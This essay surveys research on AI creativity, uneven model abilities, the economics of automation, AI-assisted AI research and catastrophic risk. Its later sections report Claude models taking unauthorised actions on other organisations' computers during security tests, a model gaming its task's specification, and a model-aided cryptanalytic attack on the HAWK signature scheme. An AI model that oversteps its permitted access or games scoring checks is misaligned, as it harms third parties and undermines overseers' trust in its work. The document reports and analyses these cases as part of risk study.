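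Larger models score higher on divergent creativity, but the gains shrink as models grow. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, found this in 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, both on the word task and in writing film synopses.

The word task may not reveal much about creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that it mainly measures novelty, and compares the models with a program that draws random words from a dictionary. The ten words only have to be unrelated; they don't have to be useful or fit together as the words of a poem do. When Bellemare-Pepin's team compared haikus and synopses, the human ones combined more distant ideas than GPT-4's. However, the people who wrote them were probably skilled writers, unlike most of those who took the word test.

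### Time is a river

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied variety more directly in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same nine-word motto when asked for one for a self-help page.

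The original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and these scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison exaggerates the sameness, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. When they compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief, between 20% and 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so a real but smaller effect remains.

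Newer models still repeat themselves. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 80.5% included a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer's team tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. Neither study measured how often people would choose a river today. Schaeffer's team tried to find out in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers they had paid people to write.

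The strongest rewordings of the prompt, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images, cut the share of answers with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

### Better stories that are more alike

AI can reduce variety even when people do the writing. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could request one opening idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

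When writers had up to five ideas available, their stories were rated 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. Most of the benefit went to people who had scored low on the unrelated-words test. Their stories improved by 10.7% in novelty and by up to 26.6% in how well written they were, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

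The assisted stories were also more similar to one another, by about a tenth of the whole range of similarity found among the unassisted stories. That loss of variety is modest, and the AI ideas in the experiment all came from the same model. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma because each writer gains by using AI while readers as a group get less variety.

A later experiment suggests that the type of story changes too. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, stories mixed an average of 3.55 genres when people did most of the creative work, and 4.07 when they mainly approved what the AI had written. As the AI did more, each story had more variety within it, but fewer stories drew on personal experience and more were fantasy, crime or science fiction.

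Models don't have to write in a chatbot's usual style. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert writers compared human writing with text from AI fine-tuned on high-quality books, without knowing which was which. Many who learned they had preferred the AI's version said they could no longer confidently tell the two apart, and some began to doubt their own expertise. More training can evidently undo some effects of earlier tuning. However, people chose the books, so the result shows that a model can write well in an existing style, which is easier than inventing one.

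### New constructions in mathematics

The best evidence of originality comes from mathematics, where experts can verify that a new construction works. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could grow only very slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026, as Aaronson reported, an OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points with about *n*<sup>1+*ε*</sup> such pairs, where *ε* is roughly 10<sup>−38</sup>. Any fixed *ε* above zero, however small, is enough to refute the conjecture.

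The model's method used known results from algebraic number theory, a part of mathematics distant from the problem. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the exponent to about 1.014. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, researchers adapted the main technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. This later work is better evidence of originality than a rating, because it shows that other people found the idea worth building on.

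Dana Moshkovitz's judgement of the Unique Games proof is even more striking because she had spent years looking for a proof herself. The proof depends on a code, here a way of writing out a message with so much repetition that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few places. Earlier attempts had used two standard codes. The Hadamard code records whether each group of bits in the message contains an odd (1) or even (0) number of ones, so the message 11 becomes 0110. The long code records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the message.

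Moshkovitz called the AI's code completely new and "some alien craziness" in messages that her husband, Aaronson, published the next day. She also complained that the paper was horribly written. She then studied it for weeks with other experts. In a talk summary that Aaronson posted on October 30, she still described the innovation as a new code construction, but she now called it "Hadamard with a noise test", because it turned out to be related to a code that experts had used for decades.

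### Whether recombining ideas is original

Critics can object that all of this is a rearrangement of the human work in the training data. The Yale Review describes a related view, that language models are a cultural technology like the library or the printing press, which give people access to what others have already worked out. The comparison suggests that language models aren't original, since a library isn't.

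The usual reply is that people recombine ideas too. Zhuo's team cites the associative theory of creativity, which holds that creating something means forming new combinations of what one knows. If using known results ruled out originality, Sawin's improvement and most theorems that people have proved would not count as original either. It makes more sense to ask how hard a combination was to find and whether it leads to anything further. The unit-distance construction was hard to find and has led to further work, unlike the comparison of time to a river.

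The objection still has some force, because people can draw on experiences that nobody has written down. Readers may lose some of this when AI-assisted stories use less personal experience. Outsiders also can't easily check what a model had access to. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that after OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, an academic suggested that its model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this.

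### Choosing what to work on

It may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking, so reinforcement learning provides little feedback on choosing one. The October results in mathematics began with a list of existing problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 of them. He quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who says nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, though Gans expects this to change soon.

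Good conjectures often come out of failed attempts to prove older ones. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that these attempts also give mathematicians taste, a sense of which techniques and questions are promising. If AI solves the open problems too quickly, people may lose the experience they need to come up with new ones. Moshkovitz is more hopeful about one possible future, in which people with vision and creative ideas would use AI to check those ideas and carry them out.

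The most careful test of models' own ideas comes from AI research. In an earlier study, experts rated a model's research proposals as more novel than those of other experts. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Reviewers scored the papers from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas came from.

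| | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure. The AI's ideas also had lower final scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Even the novelty scores fell, which suggests that experts can't judge originality reliably from a proposal alone.

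The ideas came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a leading model from late 2026. Epoch AI's finding that newer models reused existing ideas in its research tasks suggests that the weakness persists. Using AI to select the best proposals may not solve it either. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews of papers focus on technical validity and discuss novelty less than expert reviews do.

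## What uneven ability means for automation

Much paid work requires little originality, so a model can be worth using even if its ideas are weak. It doesn't have to learn efficiently either, because its developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over a huge number of uses. Whether people lose work depends partly on how much of each job the model can do.

### Paying for training once

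In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read every public project on the code-sharing site GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train that person, who would have few working years left and could work on only one project at a time. A trained model can work on thousands at once.

If training costs *F*, the model does the task *N* times, and each use costs *c*, then

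cost per use = *F*/*N* + *c*

If a person does the task for *w*, the model is cheaper once *N* exceeds *F*/(*w* − *c*).

As an invented example, suppose a person earning $50 an hour takes two hours to prepare one type of financial report, so the labor cost per report, *w*, is $100. A developer spends $100 million on expert examples and training to automate the work. Each automated report then costs $2 in computing and $10 for 12 minutes of human checking. A person has to redo one report in ten, which adds an average of $10 per report. The total cost per report, *c*, is therefore $22. Automation saves $78 per report, so the developer's spending pays off after $100 million / $78, or about 1.28 million reports.

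| Reports prepared | Training cost per report | Total cost per report |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $100,022 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $1,022 |
| 1.28 million | $78 | $100 |
| 10 million | $10 | $32 |
| 1 billion | $0.10 | $22.10 |

If the model learned so inefficiently that training cost $1 billion, a billion reports would still cost only $23 each, including $1 for training. Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% would save $9 a report, so at that volume reliability matters much more than the cost of training.

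By the same calculation, the approach fails when companies need too few reports or the rules change too often. If companies need only 20,000 of these reports a year, the model saves $1.56 million a year and takes 64 years to recover the cost of its training. Suppose instead that companies need two million reports a year, but every six months new rules, which an accountant might learn in an afternoon, force the developer to repeat the training. The million reports prepared between changes save $78 million, which is less than the $100 million that retraining costs.

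A general-purpose model can often avoid these costs. Its developer has already paid for pretraining, so a rare task that the model can do without further training adds nothing to *F*. If a rule change is simple, a user can put it in the prompt. The problem remains for rare or fast-changing tasks that take practice to learn. Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that more money doesn't solve the problem for work that nobody can repeat under the same conditions, such as winning a court case.

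People use Claude for rare tasks as well as common ones. In late 2025, Anthropic found over 3,000 kinds of work task in a sample of chats. The ten most common made up 24% of the conversations, and the rest averaged about 0.025% each. Use was more concentrated among businesses that connect their own software to the model, where the top ten tasks made up 32% of the traffic, up from 28% in Anthropic's previous report. These figures don't show how well Claude did the rare tasks.

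### Complement or replacement

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, hypothesize that very uneven systems are more likely to complement workers than replace them, because people remain valuable wherever the system is weak. In their hypothesis, a system with more even abilities might have little effect on jobs until it became better value than a worker, and then replace people quickly and on a large scale. They also expect that some systems could replace workers in particular industries well before becoming expert at everything, if the systems' weakest skills were good enough.

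Even a system that complements each worker can reduce the number of workers. If it does half the work on every insurance claim, ten employees can handle twice as many claims. Their employer needs all ten if the number of claims doubles, but only five if it stays the same. In programming, Patel expects more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes them more productive.

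The same model can help people with tasks or do whole tasks for them. According to Anthropic's usage data, just over half of Claude chats in late 2025 involved a person learning, getting feedback or working through a task with the model. Businesses that connected Claude to their own software mostly handed over whole tasks.

A separate Anthropic study of its coding agent found that people with more knowledge of the subject succeeded more often, which fits the idea that AI complements workers. But people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers. The agent seems to have made knowledge of the subject more useful while partly replacing programming skill.

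### Fewer jobs for beginners

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from US payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026 and divided occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could affect. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so AI had not caused widespread job losses.

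Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The shortfall arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

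Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's records to separate occupations in which people hand tasks over to Claude from those in which they work with it. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over. Working with Claude had no clear relationship with their employment, but it was associated with 2.4 percentage points more growth for workers aged 41 to 49.

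This partly supports the hypothesis, but suggests that it applies better to particular jobs than to a system as a whole. Beginners rely heavily on knowledge written down in textbooks and procedures, which models can learn from text. Experienced workers also use what they have learned through practice. The same uneven model may therefore be able to do most of a junior employee's job but much less of a senior one's. A direct test would also need jaggedness scores for successive models.

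Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that AI is not the most plausible explanation. Interest rates, for example, began rising in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. However, Brynjolfsson's estimate hardly changed when his team allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap kept growing after rates began to fall.

Education is a more serious complication. When the team adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated decline in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, shrank from 18 points to 9. That could mean that something else has hurt graduates' job prospects, or that AI affects graduate jobs most because it is good at what universities teach. Also, between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but 2.2 in a national survey, which is too small to rule out chance. However,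 SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK.

### How much AI research AI does

AI companies also want to automate their own research, and their models' abilities are uneven there too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The table combines three of the study's figures for particular kinds of work with two from a Russian account of it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

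| Task | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The low score for building environments matters because reinforcement learning needs many of them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the overall improvement may also have come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

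In one internal OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. But OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

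The tasks that agents can't do limit how much they speed up the whole process. If agents make a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If half the work is done ten times as fast, the whole is done only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Doing the same for 90% of the work makes the whole 5.3 times as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this problem and adds that a shortage of computing for experiments could become more important as other delays shrink.

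Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company based this estimate on internal messages and documents, using a six-level scale from Epoch AI. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

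Google DeepMind reported no significant overall speed-up in October, in an assessment that drew on a survey of 12 senior staff (*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*, 2026). AI wrote over 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's work. An internal index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, up from 0.091 before, but this 30% increase was not statistically significant. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more investment and computing.

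About six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the lab's faster progress to advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its successors. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) gives no measurements to support this. The October report is therefore the better evidence, although it may not reflect the latest models. Both statements could be true if AI has become useful in many parts of development but has not yet measurably changed the overall trend.

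OpenAI's figures also suggest that progress has sped up only modestly. On its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, its leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but the increase is small compared with the growth in the share of research that AI does. Completing more tasks doesn't speed up progress much if researchers are waiting for computing power or a good idea.

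### Whether slow learners can find a better way to learn

Patel says that AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data. This plan is not contradictory, because a slow process can produce an efficient learner. Evolution needed an enormous number of lives to produce the human brain, which learns from comparatively little data.

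The search also suits current models in some ways. A program can train a small network on a fixed amount of text and measure its loss, then repeat this with thousands of different methods. Models already do some such work well. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable set a record for training an image classifier quickly. Earlier models had mostly made small adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule, but Fable introduced new ideas. As the title indicates, Fable also exploited loopholes in the task, which is a danger for any search guided by an automatic score.

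Anthropic has tested agents on a more open question, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers made modest progress in about a week. The agents came close to solving the problem in over 800 hours of combined work, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026). But people had chosen the problem, and finding a better way to learn may require noticing that researchers have been asking the wrong question.

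Claude is also getting better at choosing what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched a researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. One OpenAI researcher said that people still had better ideas about what was worth pursuing, but the researcher had no confidence that this would last.

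*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a less encouraging experiment. A Princeton-led team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars for computing and six days to work. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats instead of trying another approach. The experiment covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, so it can't show how often agents would fail. But an agent that gives up on a promising idea after one bad test would be poorly suited to finding a new learning method.

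Diminishing returns are another obstacle. Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI progress would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simple model shows what that means. Suppose each improvement leads to another that is *r* times as large. The total is then

1 + *r* + *r*<sup>2</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

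for any *r* below 1. If the feedback is a fifth of what is needed, *r* is 0.2 and the total is only 1.25 times the first improvement. The process sustains itself only if *r* reaches 1. Naam admits that the estimate could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also makes an exception for a major conceptual breakthrough, and a way to learn as efficiently as people do might be one. His argument therefore applies more to a runaway series of improvements than to a single important discovery.

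Small, quick experiments may also lead agents to the wrong discoveries. A method that helps a small network may not help a large one, and checking this takes a lot of computing. Loss on a fixed amount of text is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether a system could learn a new job from a few weeks of experience. Each test of that ability would take a few weeks, so agents could try far fewer methods.

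## What narrowness means for risk

The gaps that keep AI models from doing whole jobs also limit the harm they could do on their own, because a long harmful plan needs many skills and can fail if one is missing. But people can fill those gaps, so a model with a single dangerous ability may still help someone cause harm.

### Protection from missing skills

Morris and colleagues argue that an AI system with very uneven abilities may be a specialist that cannot carry out a complicated plan across several fields without human help. They think people would be less likely to lose control of such a system than of one with more even abilities, but say researchers still need to test this.

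To see how the protection works, suppose a plan has five stages, each needing a different skill, and fails if any stage fails.

| Situation | Success at each of four stages | Success at the weak stage | Success of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven model | 95% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Its strong skills improve | 99% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Its weak skill improves | 95% | 50% | 41% |
| A skilled person does the weak stage | 95% | 90% | 73% |

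Almost all the protection comes from the model's weakest skill, so it can disappear quickly when that skill improves or a person does that part of the work. The protection also depends on someone noticing the failures, because if the uneven model could start again each time, it would have an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

Real risk assessments depend on this kind of protection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or acting on goals their developers did not intend. Its reasons were that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that training was unlikely to have made them severely misaligned, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent much of the harm.

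METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the alignment training and safeguards. They considered the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was not an independent test of the models.

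In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because other evidence suggested that the model could not do research in key fields. Anthropic's own evidence did not establish this. For example, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

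A risk judgement that relies on gaps in a model's abilities may not hold for the next model, because with fewer gaps the risk can rise even if training and safeguards are just as good. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

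The gaps may also be closing faster. Four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic estimated that progress there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. It also comes from scores on well-specified tests, and gaps in judgment may close more slowly because they are harder to measure and train away.

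Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, still has gaps of that kind. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which experts used the model for difficult research tasks. In one task, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very useful for reviewing literature and doing calculations, but it overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered.

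### One dangerous peak

A person who misuses a model needs it only for the skills they lack. The model doesn't have to plan the whole attack or understand its consequences.

Anthropic treated one such peak as a reason to delay a release. Its Mythos-class models were extremely good at finding security flaws in software. The company had them in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking, according to a statement by Dario Amodei in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It first gave access to organisations that could use the model to fix important software (Mowshowitz, *Claude Mythos*). A delay like this helps only until someone else has a model with the same ability.

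The same model also found weaknesses in the mathematics behind cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had reached the third round of a US standards competition.

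A cryptographic scheme with *n* bits of security takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to break, so losing one bit halves the work. The attack cut the estimated work for a small practice version of HAWK from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup> steps, a factor of about 67 million, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026). One server could then recover a working key for the practice version in under four hours. The security of the versions meant for real use fell from 150 bits to 108 and from 288 to 182, still far beyond any practical attack.

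The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The researcher who guided the model did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, so the model supplied expertise that the person lacked. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics, which he finds particularly concerning. If he is right, other schemes may have weaknesses that experts could have found but did not.

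HAWK is also an example of a peak making people safer. Nobody had deployed the scheme, and PostQuantum.com reported that its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. The case suited current models unusually well because software could test whether a recovered key worked. Anthropic's staff also chose the project, paid for the computing and did extensive checking. The case is therefore good evidence that a peak can replace scarce expertise, but weaker evidence about what a criminal with less money and support could do.

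### Narrow tasks and harmful side effects

A system can also do harm while carrying out a task given with good intentions. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant in Jewish folklore that follows orders too literally. A model might write excellent code but not recognise that running it would damage a system other people depend on.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic had also switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests.

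The false instructions explain part of what happened, since attacking an imaginary computer harms nobody. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the behaviour to motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access, so an accidental connection can't explain that case.

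Anthropic found the first three incidents among about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. At that rate, a million similar tests would produce about 21 incidents. Ordinary use should produce far fewer, because these tests removed the models' safeguards and asked them to break into computers.

It is unclear how much a lack of common sense contributed to the incidents. If a model fails to recognise that a computer is real, better general ability should help. If it recognises this but continues in order to finish the task, greater ability could make the problem worse.

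Some Anthropic researchers expect failures on hard tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, explains that their argument depends on dividing a model's errors into two parts:

average squared error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. The average squared error is 16 for both, but only the first model always errs in the same direction. The researchers found that errors became more scattered as tasks got harder.

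Kinne objects that this method needs a known right answer, so it can't show how models fail in open-ended work. Models don't always make scattered errors even on tasks with right answers, and in the clicking test described earlier they mostly repeated their own mistakes. An accident can still be catastrophic if the system controls something important.

### Trusting a model too widely

Morris and colleagues warn that people who see a model do brilliantly at one task may overestimate its weakest abilities. When a person does brilliantly at one task, it is often reasonable to guess that they are capable at others.

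Suppose a user finds that a model's programming answers are right 98% of the time and therefore checks only one in 20. The user then asks for 100 answers about tax law, where the model is right 80% of the time. Checking five of them will catch about one of the 20 mistakes, so about 19 will get through, compared with about two in 100 programming answers.

Morris and colleagues report no experiment showing how often this happens. The 2023 study of management consultants is consistent with their warning, since AI made some of the consultants' work worse, but misplaced trust may not have been the only cause.

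They suggest giving users a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses, or having the model warn users when a request falls in a weak area. They admit that such information could confuse them. Automatic warnings would also require a model to recognise its own limits, but Epoch AI found that models preferred their own work to better work by people.

### Tracking the peaks and the floor

AI companies' safety policies mainly look for peaks in specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. Morris and colleagues recommend also tracking the floor, a model's general level of ability across tasks. A higher floor makes new peaks more likely and gives a model more of the reasoning and planning needed to combine its skills. But tracking only the floor could miss a dangerous peak that appears while the general level is still low.

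The jaggedness index is not enough for this purpose. The table shows scores for three invented models, in standard deviations above or below the average person.

| Model | Hacking | Planning | Common sense | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1.89 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.47 |

The index rises with model B, which is much better at hacking than at other skills, then falls with model C, whose other skills have caught up. But C is as good at hacking as B and much better at carrying out a plan by itself. Risk can therefore grow while the index falls, so a regulator would need to look at the separate scores.

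Tests of a model alone can also miss abilities it gains from its harness, the software around it. For example, a change of harness filled a gap in GPT-6 Astra's ability to play unfamiliar games. If a company judges a model safe because it loses track of long tasks, a better harness could undermine that judgement without any new training.

### If AI learned from less data

Developers now close many skill gaps one at a time by buying examples or building training environments for each skill. A system that learned as efficiently as a person could close many gaps at once, including in fields with little data. Once the system had learned a job, its owner could copy it thousands of times.

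Such progress could be sudden because the data centres already exist. A commenter on the LessWrong essay about the data gap argued that someone could invent a prototype at any time and scale it to the level of the leading models within a year. The commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had become central to training leading models during 2025 alone. Safety testing would also become harder, because a system that kept learning could gain a dangerous skill after passing its tests.

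Governments could try to control this by limiting the computing used for training. Few companies make advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. Whether such limits would still work depends on two quantities:

total computing = amount of data × computing per unit of data

Training a standard network takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A model with a trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens would therefore need 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a legal limit of 10<sup>26</sup> would prevent it. A new method that needed only a thousandth of the data, with the same computing per token, would reduce the total to 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>, far below the limit. But if the method also used 1,000 times as much computing per token, the total would stay the same and the limit would still prevent the training.

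Byrnes expects a method that needs much less of both. If he is right that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, limits on data centres could not prevent people from building one. Training might still take a long time, because he is describing a system that runs at human speed. A person has been awake for nearly 100,000 hours by age 18, and the card would have to run continuously for about 11 years to get through that much experience, although the system might not need all of it.

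The LessWrong essay concludes that limits on training would still work, because most known ways to save data use more computing. A few methods, such as starting with cellular automata, save both, but the savings have been small so far. The essay estimates that training a human-level system would take at least 1,000 times as much computing as the best gaming card could provide. Many companies and universities could afford 1,000 such cards, so the limits would be much easier to enforce if the true figure were closer to a million.

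The essay is much less confident about controlling trained models. A trained model can be far smaller than the system that produced it, so a human-level one might run on a gaming graphics card even if training it took a data centre. It probably couldn't improve itself much on that card, since learning and planning need more computing power. But limits on training wouldn't stop people from using released or stolen copies.

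### Building narrow systems on purpose

Some researchers think developers should avoid building a single general system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed a collection of AI services, each with a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Together they could do almost anything, including developing new services, but none would need lasting goals of its own. People would decide what to ask for and how to use the results.

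In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous, so he would allow it. To prevent systems that combine all three, he proposes limiting computing to about 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running a system, along with strict legal liability for developers.

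The main objection is that general systems are more useful. A general-purpose model can do tasks too rare to justify building a special tool, and it can move between the parts of a project without a person to connect them. Gwern argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that systems that can act on their own would outcompete those that only give advice. If so, a company that kept to narrow tools would lose customers to one that didn't. Aguirre's answer is to set the limits by law, which would require agreement between countries as well as companies.

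Narrow systems can also be combined into a general one. A program that passes each request to a separate system for planning, programming or research may look to its user like a single general assistant. Drexler accepts that services will work together, but his proposal depends on people being able to inspect what passes between them. Each inspection takes time, so a user in a hurry has a reason to remove it.

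A language model's skill at one task is also difficult to get without its breadth, because pretraining supplies much of both. Anthropic restricts access to particular abilities instead. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. These keep the model generally useful while blocking some of the abilities where it is dangerously strong, which is almost the opposite of what Drexler and Aguirre recommend. Amodei says the biology safeguards also block a significant amount of legitimate research.

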